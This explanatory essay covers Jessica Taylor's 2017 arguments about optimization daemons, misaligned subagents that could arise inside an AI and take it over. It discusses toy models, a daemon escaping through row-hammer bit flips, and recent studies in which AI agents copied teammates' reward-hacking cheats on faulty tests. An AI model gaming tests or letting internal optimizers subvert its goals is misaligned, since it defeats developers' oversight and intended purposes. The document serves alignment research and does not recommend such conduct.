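# Jessica Taylor's argument that efficient agents would defend themselves against internal optimization daemons

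## Optimization daemons, and why an ideal agent might not have them

An optimization daemon is an optimizer that arises inside a system under heavy optimization and pursues goals other than the system's own. The term comes from AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The usual example is human evolution. Natural selection favours whatever gets genes copied, but it produced humans, who make plans, want things for their own sake and use contraception, which limits the copying of their genes. An advanced AI that searches hard for good plans or internal components might likewise end up with a component that has its own goals.

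In February 2017 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published two short posts on whether optimization daemons would be a problem for a very capable agent. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the posts to 11 and 23 February. In the first, Taylor argued that an ideal agent need not fear daemons, because it could know whatever its parts knew. In the second, she argued that a real agent would have some daemons even if it used its computing resources as efficiently as possible, and that it would use part of those resources for an "immune system" against them. Both claims can be true, and how much the two agents differ depends on how much of its resources an agent must use to find out what its own parts know.

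Taylor had worked on both of MIRI's main lines of research. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduced a report on eight research problems in machine learning, which listed Taylor as first author, alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the same month as the daemon posts, reported that she had also written up the main motivations for the institute's older and more abstract programme, "highly reliable agent design". That programme studied idealized models of agents in the hope that understanding them would make researchers less confused about real agents.

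The posts belong to that tradition, and so does the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where Taylor published them. The forum opened to the public in March 2015 for technical discussion of MIRI's research problems. LaVictoire's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (MIRI, 2015) describes the aim as foundations that would still work for a machine that has more general problem-solving ability than its developers and can modify itself or build successors. Many contributions were closer to working notes than to papers. Taylor's first post begins by saying that it mostly restates points Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had already made in comments. The AI Alignment Forum replaced the site in 2018 (EA Forum Wiki, *AI Alignment Forum*).

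### The definition and its history

Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, set out the idea in *Optimization daemons*, an article probably from 2016 on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. He starts from the claim that a system under enough optimization pressure can itself become an optimizer, or even an intelligence. In the natural selection example, DNA underwent selection for a very long time, and in one lineage it came to specify brains that could pursue goals by reasoning about consequences. Selection kept these brains because their goals at first tracked reproductive fitness well. Then people began to create and share ideas. Their capabilities grew quickly, their circumstances changed, and what they wanted no longer matched what spread their genes.

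Yudkowsky calls the new optimizer a daemon of the old process, so humans are daemons of natural selection. His AI example is a system that heavily optimizes one of its internal components until a daemon emerges from that component and takes over. The daemon's goal is to maximize some quantity that used to correlate with available memory. While the correlation held, nobody would have had reason to notice the difference. Yudkowsky also warns that although people turned out more humane than natural selection, this gives no reason to expect a daemon inside an AI to be humane.

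He then lists four conditions, and wants at least one of them to hold wherever an AI applies optimization pressure:

- The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and the developers know this reliably. Yudkowsky thought the first half seemed true of every system then in existence.
- The thing under optimization is too restricted to contain a daemon, however hard the search. His example is a three-layer neural network without feedback connections and with fewer than a trillion neurons.
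- The AI understands optimization and the daemon problem well enough to avoid creating separate mechanisms that reason. A rule against one particular type of daemon may not be enough, since a strong optimizer tends to find the nearest thing the rule fails to cover.
- The AI creates only subagents that share all of its goals and safety properties. If the same shutdown button must stop the original AI, for example, it must stop the subagents too.

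The worry about optimization daemons predates the term. On 31 December 2003, the computer engineer Wei Dai sent a message to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, that began, "Why are we not faithful servants of our genes?" Dai, who later reprinted the message in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI*, answered that genes had two ways to control brains. One was hardwired desire, which people can get around with birth control. The other was beliefs absorbed in childhood, such as belief in a God who wants people to be fertile, but since the printing press, rival ideas had been evolving too fast for those beliefs to keep up. Dai expected a superintelligence to get around its makers' constraints just as easily.

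The message ended with a more hopeful suggestion. If a superintelligence consists of several internal agents, its designers could try to make the channels between those agents unfit for passing on such ideas. This proposal for internal defence came thirteen years before Taylor's, but Dai now says that the message has aged well except for its last paragraph, which contains this suggestion. Dai also says that the message went mostly unnoticed and that MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016. The LessWrong Wiki gives "optimization daemons" as an earlier name for what researchers now call mesa-optimizers.

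### The Neptune rocket

Textbook models of a rational agent usually give it beliefs and a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, but no internal parts that could work against it. Taylor (2017), in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, considers an agent that does have such a part, an optimization daemon, and asks whether the daemon would harm it.

The agent wants to design a rocket that will reach Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens have their own values, but they may well have a reason to provide a design that works, because a working rocket is useful for almost any purpose, including theirs. However, the design might also include, for instance, robots programmed to pursue the aliens' values once they reach Neptune.

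Researchers around MIRI already took this kind of set-up seriously, because they thought a brute-force search for programs that predict well might find programs with reasoning agents inside them. Taylor also draws a parallel with humans, who, given powerful enough computers, might find that the easiest way to solve hard mathematical problems was to build a general AI whose values they did not share and ask it.

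Taylor finds the agent's state of knowledge puzzling. The agent has reason to ask the aliens only if it expects a better rocket from their thinking than from its own, yet their thinking happens in a simulation on the agent's computer. She asks why the agent should do better "by thinking about thinking about rockets" than by thinking about rockets.

Taylor makes the question precise with a toy model in which a rocket design is a string of symbols. Each design has a degree of success, which measures how well the rocket gets to Neptune, and a degree of treachery. The agent's utility rises with success and falls with treachery, and success weighs more. The agent therefore likes a loyal, working rocket best, but prefers a treacherous, working rocket to no working rocket. The aliens have a different utility function, and they favour the treacherous one of two working designs.

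Each side then observes one string. Taylor specifies both strings as logical expressions, so each side learns a logical fact. A logical fact is a truth fixed by mathematics or computation, such as the output of a program, and a limited agent may not yet know it. After seeing their string, the aliens send the agent a message, which the agent reads before picking a design.

The result depends on whether the agent can also see the aliens' string. Taylor gives an example where it cannot, using a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length output with no visible pattern. A design works if its hash begins with 100 zeros and fails otherwise. The first bit of the design determines whether it is treacherous. The agent learns nothing from its own observation. The aliens observe a pair of strings, most naturally read as two working designs, one loyal and one treacherous.

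For a good hash function, the best known way to find a working design is to try strings one after another. Each try has a 1 in 2^100 chance of success, so the search takes about 10^30 attempts on average. At a trillion attempts a second, that would take about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. But checking a design that someone else supplies takes only one evaluation of the hash.

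Taylor assumes that both sides follow causal decision theory, under which an agent picks whichever act has the best consequences given its current situation. The aliens send the treacherous design. The agent computes its hash, counts 100 zeros and knows that the rocket will fly. Any other string it could write down would almost certainly fail, so it builds the treacherous rocket.

In this version of the story, the agent knows the design is treacherous because the first bit of the string marks it as such. It accepts the design anyway, because the aliens have something it cannot get elsewhere and they choose the terms. The assumption about decision theory matters here too. If the agent could commit in advance to refusing every treacherous design, and the aliens knew this, they would have a reason to send the loyal one, provided that a loyal rocket was worth something to them. An agent that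 decides only after the message arrives cannot make this threat.

If the agent can also see the aliens' string, it knows both designs and builds the loyal one. The same reasoning applies whatever the strings in the model contain. The aliens can base their message only on what they know. If the agent already knows all of that, it learns nothing new about rockets from the message, and the best design is the same whatever the message is. The agent should therefore ignore the message, so the aliens can't use it to manipulate the agent, whatever their values are.

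Taylor argues that an ideal agent would be in this better position because the agent itself runs the simulation. Its own computer carries out all of the aliens' reasoning, so in principle the agent should be able to learn whatever they work out. She compares this to informed oversight, the problem of judging a system's output using access to how the system produced it.

An agent that simulates aliens in order to consult them violates Yudkowsky's third and fourth conditions, because it creates a separate reasoner that does not share its goals. If Taylor is right, the agent can still be safe as long as it knows everything the reasoner knows.

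In the hash example, the aliens are given their two strings. Real aliens would have to find them, and if they searched by trial and error, the agent would have to compute every attempt as part of simulating them, so consulting them would save no computation. The example therefore shows that an agent loses out when its subagent knows more than it does, but it doesn't explain how a subagent could come to know more without using more computation than the knowledge is worth.

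### Knowing what one's own computation has found

By an "ideal" agent, Taylor means one whose method of reasoning takes account of every logical fact computed in the course of its own operation, so that no subagent ever knows something the top level does not. This is a weaker requirement than knowing every logical fact. An agent that met the stronger requirement would already know the working designs and would have no use for aliens.

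Logical induction, the best theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty then available, does not meet this requirement. MIRI researchers introduced it in 2016 as a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A logical inductor works like a betting market. Shares in a statement pay out if the statement turns out to be true, and the share price serves as its probability. The traders are computer programs, each with its own rule for buying and selling. The inductor sets prices so that no trader with limited computing power can exploit the market by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Many properties that one would want in a good reasoner follow from this condition, although they hold only in the long run.

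In the short run, a trader can have information that the market's prices don't yet reflect. For example, a statement may concern the output of a long computation that one trader's program happens to run. Taylor points out that the inductor can at first get such facts only through trades, which are messages in the same sense as the aliens' rocket design. The trader's rule determines what it buys and when, and nothing guarantees that the rule will lead to accurate prices on the questions that matter to the inductor's user. So a logical inductor has some version of the rocket problem, and for this reason Taylor does not count it as an idealized agent.

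Taylor thinks it might be possible to design an algorithm without this flaw. She says the attempt could fail mainly if two conditions both hold. First, simulating agents with different values is the most efficient way to reason about some facts that have nothing directly to do with those agents, such as facts about rockets. Second, it is impossible to take in those agents' thoughts directly, without going through what they choose to say. She says this would be an interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence can have more or less any final goal. If only minds with certain values could reach certain truths efficiently, an agent with other values would have to do without those truths, use more resources to reach them, or get them from minds that want something in return.

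A commenter on the post suggested a reading of "idealized agent" on which suspicion would still make sense. Suppose a bounded agent would need on the order of 2^n steps to solve a problem of size n exactly, but has an algorithm it only partly understands that approximates the answer in about n^2 steps, with a small but unknown bias. For a problem of size 100, the algorithm takes about 10,000 steps instead of about 10^30. The agent would be foolish not to use it, but since the agent doesn't know the direction of the bias, it might reasonably treat the algorithm as a presumed enemy that acts on logical facts the agent lacks.

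The reply in the thread was that it would be weird for the approximation to know logical facts that the agent did not. The agent must have some reason to believe that the opaque algorithm approximates the exact one, and whatever supports that belief probably also lets the agent learn what the algorithm knows. The last commenter agreed that this seemed likely, but added that the learning might take an unreasonable amount of time. The commenter suspected that the information could probably be extracted into the inductor as a whole, but that doing so would conflict with making the inductor run efficiently. This was an intuition, loosely tied to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

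The gesture fits the hash example, where checking an answer is quick and finding one is hopeless, better than it fits the commenter's own case. By definition, an algorithm that finishes in n squared steps works out everything it knows within those steps, so an agent that recorded each step would hold all of it with little extra work. But the agent might not understand the record. In the rocket model, the aliens' knowledge is two strings that anyone can copy, whereas in an opaque algorithm it might be a long series of numbers that bear on rockets in a way nobody can make out. Taylor's argument needs the agent to know what its parts know, so the central question in the exchange is whether having such a record counts as knowledge, which the thread did not settle.

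Taylor narrowed the claim twelve days after the first post, in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* (2017). She summarized the original argument as saying that idealized agents can "just update on the logical observations of their subagents", and wrote that something like this was probably true in some cases but probably not in full generality.

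## Why a maximally efficient agent would need an immune system

Taylor's second post is about a maximally efficient agent, one that gets as much done with its computing resources as any agent could. Such an agent still has limits. It has to decide what is worth computing, and it takes shortcuts wherever they save more than they cost. Taylor's reasoning about it goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that could take in every logical fact its subagents work out would have little to fear from them.
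2. Real agents can't always do this, and some of their subagents end up with goals that differ from the ones they received.
3. A maximally efficient agent will therefore have some daemons, and will spend part of its resources on an "immune system" against them.
4. A daemon that takes over the agent faces the same problem. Either it has defences against daemons of its own, or they take it over in turn.
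5. Unless this goes on for ever, it ends with an agent whose defences work.
6. Any agent that uses similar means has to pay for such defences, whatever its goals are, so daemons are no special handicap for one set of goals.

Taylor says that steps 4 and 5 are not very formal, and that she would need to look at the problem from a different angle to make them precise.

Step 3 depends on what "maximally efficient" means. An efficient agent stops adding computation to its defences when that computation would do more good elsewhere. If daemons take more computation to prevent as they get rarer, the agent will stop before it has prevented all of them. If someone found a way to prevent every daemon with little computation, an efficient agent would use it, and the claim that such agents have daemons would be false.

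### Where the ideal case breaks down

The ideal agent of the first post knows whatever its parts know, but in a large agent, knowledge is spread out and gathering it takes resources. Suppose an agent runs on a thousand equal machines, with its top level on one of them. The top level can recheck at most about a thousandth of the work. It relies on the subagents' reports for the rest, and the subagents decide what to include. The agent is then back in the position of the rocket designer who could read only the aliens' message. The traders in a logical inductor are a small example of the same problem.

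Daemons can also arise through approximation. Taylor mentions subagents that become corrupted through errors in Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that approximate a probability distribution by random sampling. An MCMC sampler moves step by step through a space of possibilities, visiting likelier ones more often. The share of time it spends in a region is its estimate of that region's probability. If the samples were independent, the typical error would shrink with the square root of their number, so ten times the accuracy would take a hundred times the computation. MCMC samples usually depend on one another, which makes the error larger, and a sampler can spend its whole run in one region and miss a likelier one.

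An agent that used MCMC to choose a program for some subtask could therefore choose a bad one. Most bad programs would just do the subtask poorly. A daemon is a program that competently pursues a different goal, and the agent would be much less likely to pick one by accident. The risk is higher if the agent searches hard among capable programs and judges them by a few results that a daemon could also produce.

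Hardware can fail as well. Bits flip, and a subagent may find a way to flip them on purpose. Protecting against this takes extra memory. Ordinary server memory typically stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. Larger errors can go undetected. Engineers could add more check bits, but at some point the extra memory would be more useful for storing data.

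### The tree of goals

Taylor offers a very rough model of how daemons arise. In it, an agent is a tree with its main goal at the top and subagents with subgoals below, each of which can have subagents of its own, much as a planner breaks a task into smaller tasks. The goal can be distorted at each level, and a subagent that pursues a distorted version is a daemon.

An example with made-up numbers, not Taylor's, shows how corruption accumulates. If every node has 10 branches and there are 6 levels below the top, the lowest level has a million subagents. If each link has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal that passes through it, the chance that a goal reaches any one of these subagents intact is 0.999 to the sixth power, or about 99.4%. So on average about 0.6% of them, or some 6,000, have a corrupted goal. This percentage depends only on the depth of the tree and the reliability of each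 link, not on the number of branches.

If one of the ten links at the top fails, 100,000 of the lowest subagents get a corrupted goal at once, and there is about a 1% chance that at least one of these links fails. The ten top links account for about as much of the expected corruption as the million links at the bottom, so a check on one top link prevents roughly 100,000 times as much expected corruption as a check on one bottom link. An efficient agent in this model would therefore guard the top of the tree closely and leave many of the lowest subagents unchecked.

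The model treats failures as independent and assumes that a corrupted subagent does nothing to its neighbours, but a capable daemon might well try to corrupt them. The model also gives every link the same chance of failure, which is unlikely. In a later discussion of subsystem alignment, MIRI suggests that the problem may not be so hard for subsystems that people design completely, or for subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly. But once an agent has divided a problem as far as it knows how, it has to rely on trial and error, searching a rich space of possibilities that may contain misaligned optimizers. On this view, corruption would be most common where the agent stops delegating and starts searching.

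MIRI also points out that a subsystem can't simply learn the values of the whole agent, because subsystems and their subgoals have to be smaller than the whole. This makes it hard to meet the fourth of Yudkowsky's conditions, which requires subagents to share all of the agent's goals. A subagent that sorts a list is too small to hold those goals, but it is probably also too small to contain a daemon. The difficult cases are subagents that are capable enough to have their own goals but too small to hold all of the agent's.

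Two studies from November 2026 offer a distant analogue, though they concern teams of separate AI agents rather than daemons inside a larger agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the same model, on programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Among agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Early warnings from honest teammates worked better. In a team with one cheater whose code carried no verdict, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated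 despite a warning. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided the work among eight coders, which is a goal tree with one level. In one task they had to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, where catching more cases cost more money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, but with the less capable Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point. No coder had a rival goal. The coders kept to their own modules, tested the whole program less often than single agents and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Reviews and group chats did not reliably help. The most reliable safeguard combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the code.

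### Whale cancer

Taylor suspects that at least one defence against daemons is compatible with maximal efficiency. She argues for this with the regress in steps 4 and 5. If daemons take over an AI system, they then run a complicated system of their own, with subagents that could turn against them. If they have no defences, other daemons will replace them. Unless it is "daemons all the way down", this continues until an agent that can defend itself takes over.

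Taylor compares this with cancer in whales. A cancer can take over an individual whale, but it can't gather food, and it would need anti-cancer mechanisms too. Any organism that could do what whales do would have to use some of its resources to defend against cancer. So Taylor says cancer is no more a problem for "whale values" than for the values of other creatures that live by the same strategies.

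If all competing agents must spend the same resources on defending against daemons, none of them gains an advantage. This matters for AI alignment because people might worry that an AI with the goals they want would lose to an AI with other goals. Taylor's argument suggests that daemons alone would not cause this.

The regress shows that some agent ends up secure, but not that this agent has the original goal. For example, developers might build an agent to cure diseases, and a daemon whose only goal is to accumulate computing power might take it over. If the daemon's defences are good enough that nothing ever replaces it, the regress ends in a secure agent, as step 5 requires, but that agent does not work on curing diseases.

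On a more charitable reading, the original agent could have used whatever defences the final agent has from the start, on behalf of its own goal. If they let the final agent run efficiently, they should have let the original agent do so too. This reading gives Taylor what she wants, a defence that protects the agent without making it less efficient than its rivals, but it also assumes that the original agent finds the defences before the daemon does and that they work equally well for any goal. The second assumption is open to doubt, because a simple goal, such as making more copies of oneself, may be easier to pass down a tree and check at each level than a complicated one. In his reply, Paul Christiano raised this point and the possibility of endless daemons, which Taylor had set aside.

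The whale comparison also relies on a tumour being unable to do what a whale does to survive. Some cancers get around this by spreading to new hosts. Kattner, Zeiler and colleagues (2021), in *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology*, describe a venereal tumour of dogs that probably arose about 11,000 years ago and has survived because its living cells pass from one animal to the next. A similar cancer, which Tasmanian devils spread by biting, drove that species to the brink of extinction. These cancers don't need to gather food, because their hosts do. A daemon could likewise leave most of an agent's abilities in place and use them. The dog tumour also gives some support to the idea of an immune system, since it often shrinks after several months, once the dog's immune response starts to work.

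Biologists have proposed a similar regress in cancer. Among mammals, cancer does not become more common with body size, even though larger animals have more cells that could turn cancerous and many live longer. This is Peto's paradox. In *Why don't all whales have cancer?*, Nagy, Victor and Cropper (2007) proposed that large tumours develop tumours of their own, called hypertumours. As Kattner and colleagues explain it, a tumour has to produce signals that make blood vessels grow into it. Some of its cells might stop producing these signals but still use the vessels that other tumour cells' signals have created. If such cells multiply, they damage the tumour, and the whale may survive.

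The hypothesis requires whale tumours to have time to reach this stage before they kill. An abstract for a biology conference, also entitled *Why Don't All Whales Have Cancer*, puts a lethal tumour at 1 to 2.5 kilograms in humans and 2,500 pounds or more in blue whales, and estimates that the whale's would take at least twice as long to grow. That estimate can't assume steady doubling, because the whale's tumour would then take only a quarter longer. A one-kilogram tumour has about a trillion cells, which takes 40 doublings from a single cell, and ten more would bring it to whale size. But tumours tend to grow more slowly as they get larger, which would lengthen the extra time. Kattner and colleagues call the model largely hypothetical and add that size is a poor guide to danger, since small tumours can kill by spreading and some benign ones become enormous without killing.

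If hypertumours were the main reason whales survive, an agent might get part of its protection without having to build it, because its daemons' own daemons would keep them weak. But there is better evidence that large animals have evolved their own defences. African elephants have 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing or makes them die. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, discuss work linking bowhead whales' long lives and cancer resistance to an unusually good ability to maintain their DNA. Still, *Return to the Sea, Get Huge, Beat Cancer*, a 2019 study of whale genomes, notes that no large mammal is completely immune to cancer, and that elephants have at least a 5% lifetime risk of dying of it, far below the human figure.

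Large animals use resources to defend themselves against cancer and still get some, which fits step 3 fairly well. But this is weak evidence about maximally efficient agents, because natural selection favours reproduction, and a cancer that kills an animal after it has finished breeding does little to reduce the spread of its genes.

### Whether well-built minds have daemons at all

A commenter on Taylor's post doubted that an efficient agent would have daemons, and thought it more likely that a well-constructed mind just doesn't develop sophisticated ones. The commenter argued that plenty of powerful optimization algorithms seem to work without creating further optimizers inside them, and that low-level systems in the human brain, such as the visual system, never seem to attempt a takeover. The commenter allowed that some psychological disorders could be described as daemons, but thought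 this mostly speculation and found it silly to say the same of optical illusions.

The point about illusions is right, because an illusion is an error and a daemon is an optimizer with a goal. The visual system does a narrow job and has no obvious way to make plans about anything else. It comes close to meeting the second of Arbital's conditions for safety, which is that a component is too restricted to contain a daemon no matter how hard the search. So the example shows that a mind can have powerful parts that don't work against it. But a maximally efficient agent might not be able to consist entirely of such parts, because some subtasks, such as designing a rocket, seem to require a part that can plan.

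Brain cells also have an unusual reason to cooperate. They share nearly all their genes with the rest of the body, and those genes reach the next generation only if the body reproduces. An AI's subagents might have no such common interest unless someone gave them one. Every living brain also descends from brains that worked well enough to leave offspring, so any lineages whose visual systems worked against the rest of the brain would have died out. One would expect to see no takeovers in minds that never produce daemons, but also in minds with defences good enough that nobody notices them.

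Part of this disagreement is about what "immune system" means. If the term covers all the effort that goes into preventing daemons, it includes careful construction. Taylor and the commenter would then differ mostly about whether that effort is needed only when someone builds the agent or throughout its life. Careful construction might be enough for a machine with fixed parts, but an agent that keeps learning and setting up new subagents has to keep constructing itself, so Taylor's picture of continuing defence seems more plausible for it.

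### Goals that leave out the hardware

Taylor makes an exception for agents with platonic goals, which concern only an idealized mathematical or computational world. For example, an agent might try to get the highest possible score in a program running on a perfect, imaginary computer. Such goals look safe because an agent that cares only about mathematics seems to have no reason to interfere with the physical world.

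But the agent runs on a physical computer, which may be vulnerable to row hammer. Memory chips hold bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. If a program reads one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from the rows beside it and flip bits there, even where the program has no permission to write. This can't happen on the imaginary computer, where reading one piece of memory never changes another.

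According to Taylor, the agent will develop daemons and an immune system, but it will optimize the immune system only against attacks that are possible on the imaginary computer. It will invest in protection against subagents corrupted by MCMC errors, because those errors would lower its score in the world it cares about. It will ignore subagents that use row hammer. But subagents are still selected on the real machine, so one that gains influence by flipping bits there can keep that influence and use it in the physical world.

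Something loosely similar may have happened to the beluga whales of the St. Lawrence estuary in Canada. Cancer is very rarely recorded in whales, but Kattner and colleagues report that stranded belugas from this population had cancer at rates comparable to those in humans, and that researchers have linked this to farm and industrial pollution. The whales' defences evolved in cleaner water, and belugas under enough pressure could evolve better ones, whereas an agent with a purely platonic goal has no reason to improve its own.

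Taylor adds the qualification that most efficient ways of reasoning about logic involve learning from experience, as logical inductors do, and that an agent that learns this way could discover faults in its hardware. She mentions this as a problem for platonic goals even without daemons. Daemons add a reason to expect some of the results of hardware failure to be adversarial rather than random noise. An agent could tolerate some noise by running a calculation several times and taking the majority answer, but that would not help much against a subagent that could corrupt most of the runs in the same way.

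Taylor suggests that making the agent low-impact might help. If developers can't specify the physical world well enough to make the agent care about it in the right way, they might give it a general motive to have little effect on anything, including the physical world. The agent would then have some reason to stop a daemon that was about to escape through the memory chips. For this to work, the agent must count what its hardware does as one of its effects, so its goal would no longer be entirely platonic. Taylor does not say how the agent would measure its impact on a world that nobody had specified.

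Taylor also considers giving up some efficiency for stronger defences. She says this would require an argument that the agent would not become severely worse at its work, which is harder to make if the extra protection reduces efficiency at every level of the tree.

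## What defence at every level costs, and whether any goal can afford it

Taylor's second post ends with a worry about how many resources an immune system would use in total. She imagines that the whole world spends 10% more on security so that no nation can take it over. Each nation also spends 10% more to protect itself from its cities, each city 10% more to protect itself from individuals, and so on down to the organelles inside cells. She says total security spending would then grow by far more than 10%. An agent made of subagents within subagents might have the same problem. Taylor calls this model "fractal", because the same pattern repeats at every scale, and says she isn't sure how realistic it is.

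If each level used 10% more resources for security, the total used for security would also rise by 10%. It would rise faster only if each level added 10% of all the resources it uses, or if the increases compounded across levels. Taylor gives no formula, so the two calculations below are illustrations and not hers.

The overhead multiplies if one level's defences create more work for the level below. Taylor's example of a defence is to spend 10% more time on each MCMC inference. Suppose each step of the top sampler calls a subagent that runs its own sampler, and so on for *d* levels. If every sampler takes 10% more steps, the top one makes 10% more calls, each of which leads to 10% more calls further down, and the lowest level does 1.1^*d* times as much work. If every node has 10 branches, an agent with *n* parts at the lowest level has log₁₀ *n* levels, so the work at that level is multiplied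 by about *n*^0.041.

If each level is defended separately and the defences don't themselves need defending, each level adds 10% of the original resource use. Total resource use is then multiplied by 1 + 0.1*d*, a factor that grows with the logarithm of *n*.

| Levels | Parts at the lowest level | Factor if costs multiply | Factor if costs add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1.77 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 3.14 | 2.2 |
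| 24 | 1 trillion trillion | 9.85 | 3.4 |

Both factors grow slowly as the agent gets larger. Theorists can often ignore a constant overhead, such as an algorithm always taking twice as long as its rival, but here no constant is large enough for agents of every size. To prove that an aligned agent never needs more than, say, twice the resources of an unaligned one, someone would first have to rule out the fractal model. Taylor therefore expected the model's plausibility alone to be an obstacle to a formal analysis of AI alignment.

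An agent could limit the total overhead by devoting less to defence at each level down. If the overhead starts at 10% and halves with every level, the total never exceeds about 21%, however deep the tree is. But most levels of a very deep tree would then have almost no protection, including many with subagents capable enough to become daemons.

### How efficient an agent with any goal can be

If every agent has to devote resources to the same defences, the burden gives none of them an advantage, as Taylor argued with her example of whales. The burden matters more if agents with some goals can avoid it. That possibility is relevant to the orthogonality thesis, which has a weak and a strong form.

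According to the weak form in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, for any feasible goal, such as making paperclips, an arbitrarily intelligent agent could exist that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or strangely built, and that it faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. In the article's example, aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great many, and under the strong form, an agent that simply wants paperclips could do at least as well. The thesis doesn't cover goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

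In the article, a goal's difficulty includes only the search for actions in the outside world. If agents with certain goals also have special trouble making sure they keep pursuing them, that counts against the thesis. The strong form could still hold if every agent needed the same resources for its immune system, but not if agents with some goals could do without one.

Readers of the article could vote on how likely the thesis was, and several, including Yudkowsky, put it at 99%. Christiano (2015) found this surprising. He thought the thesis had little bearing on real systems if it allowed an arbitrarily dumb search with unlimited computing power, and 99% seemed "clearly crazy" to him if it required high efficiency. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be enough for a paperclip maximizer to be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically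 advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, asymptotic efficiency, under which the agent's efficiency relative to the best possible agent approaches 1 as systems become more sophisticated. Under the fractal model, a defended agent can't meet this standard if some rival can do without the defences, because the defended agent's relative efficiency then falls towards zero. Even with a standard of 50%, Christiano would only have called the thesis very likely. He also thought it more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

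In the comments on the Arbital article, Christiano gave three examples of how it might fail. In one, an early version of the daemon problem, a powerful agent might have many internal processes and need constant effort to stop the ones best at spreading themselves from taking over. An agent that only wants to reproduce and gain influence could save some of this effort by letting its internal character change with the competition. In another, optimizing sensory signals might be a core feature of some useful algorithms, and an agent with goals in the outside world would have to use a constant fraction of its resources to redirect those algorithms.

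Christiano's remaining example is that complicated goals take more work if goals have to shape behaviour even in fairly small parts of an agent. An agent that uses a billionth of its storage for its goal can fit only one copy of a one-megabyte goal in every petabyte, so smaller parts have to work without a full copy. They could store a pointer instead, such as "do whatever the note in that envelope says", but even a pointer may take more space than the simplest goals do.

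Yudkowsky also asked how much a small loss of efficiency would matter. Christiano answered with a toy model in which the more productive of two projects takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two in either direction, so a project with a 5% disadvantage still has about a 48% chance of winning. The disadvantage matters more with more competitors, or if the race lasts long enough for luck to average out. Overall, Christiano guessed that the resulting loss might be some tenths of a percent, which he called "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

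He insisted on asymptotic efficiency for a different reason. He wrote that it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. A researcher who aims for full efficiency is less likely to make this mistake, so he preferred that standard unless it turned out to be unachievable.

### Daemons all the way down

In a comment on Taylor's second post, Christiano returned to these doubts. Taylor had argued that a succession of takeovers must end with an agent that can defend itself, unless it is "daemons all the way down". Christiano found the exception fairly plausible. A daemon that has taken over an agent might accept that its own daemons will eventually replace it. It loses something when they do, but on average it gains as much by taking over others, and it doesn't have to spend resources on an immune system.

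The main threat to this arrangement is a daemon that takes over its parent and then builds defences so that nothing can replace it. Christiano thought that these defectors would lose anyway if competition inside the agent was fierce enough, presumably because they would have to spend resources on defence. The arithmetic above suggests that this may depend on how close they are to the bottom of the tree, where defence takes fewer resources. If the overhead multiplies from level to level, defending itself raises a daemon's resource needs by 21% when it has two levels below it, and more than triples them when it has twelve.

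The gains and losses also balance only for values that are common among daemons. If people build an agent to serve human values and daemons take it over, those people lose. They have no particular reason to expect that daemons elsewhere will share human values and make up for the loss.

So Christiano concluded that if fractal immune systems add overhead that grows with the logarithm of complexity, the orthogonality thesis is probably false. Efficient agents would pursue a "grand bargain" among whatever values efficient daemons tend to have, and values like ours would not have a large share in it. People couldn't prevent this directly, but they might be able to coordinate and trade by refusing to build an efficient but daemon-prone agent until they had confirmed that the daemons would give them enough in return. Christiano called this kind of thing radically confusing and doubted that humans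 would sort it out. He considered this scenario the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to fail.

But Christiano also thought it quite unlikely that the constants were bad enough to make this an unrecoverable problem today. His 2015 example of a race between two projects shows how much depends on them. Suppose one project defends every level, its rival has no defences, and the overhead multiplies across levels. At 10% overhead per level, the defended project's chance of winning is about 28% with six levels and 12% with twelve. At 1% per level, it is about 48% with six levels, the same as in Christiano's original example. If the rival needs the same defences, the chance is 50% whatever the overhead. Nobody in the discussion had measured either the overhead per level or the number of levels, so Christiano's judgement about the constants was an informed guess. He was firmer that a logarithmic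 overhead, however small, would be a "dealbreaker" for any attempt to prove asymptotic efficiency.

### Obliqueness

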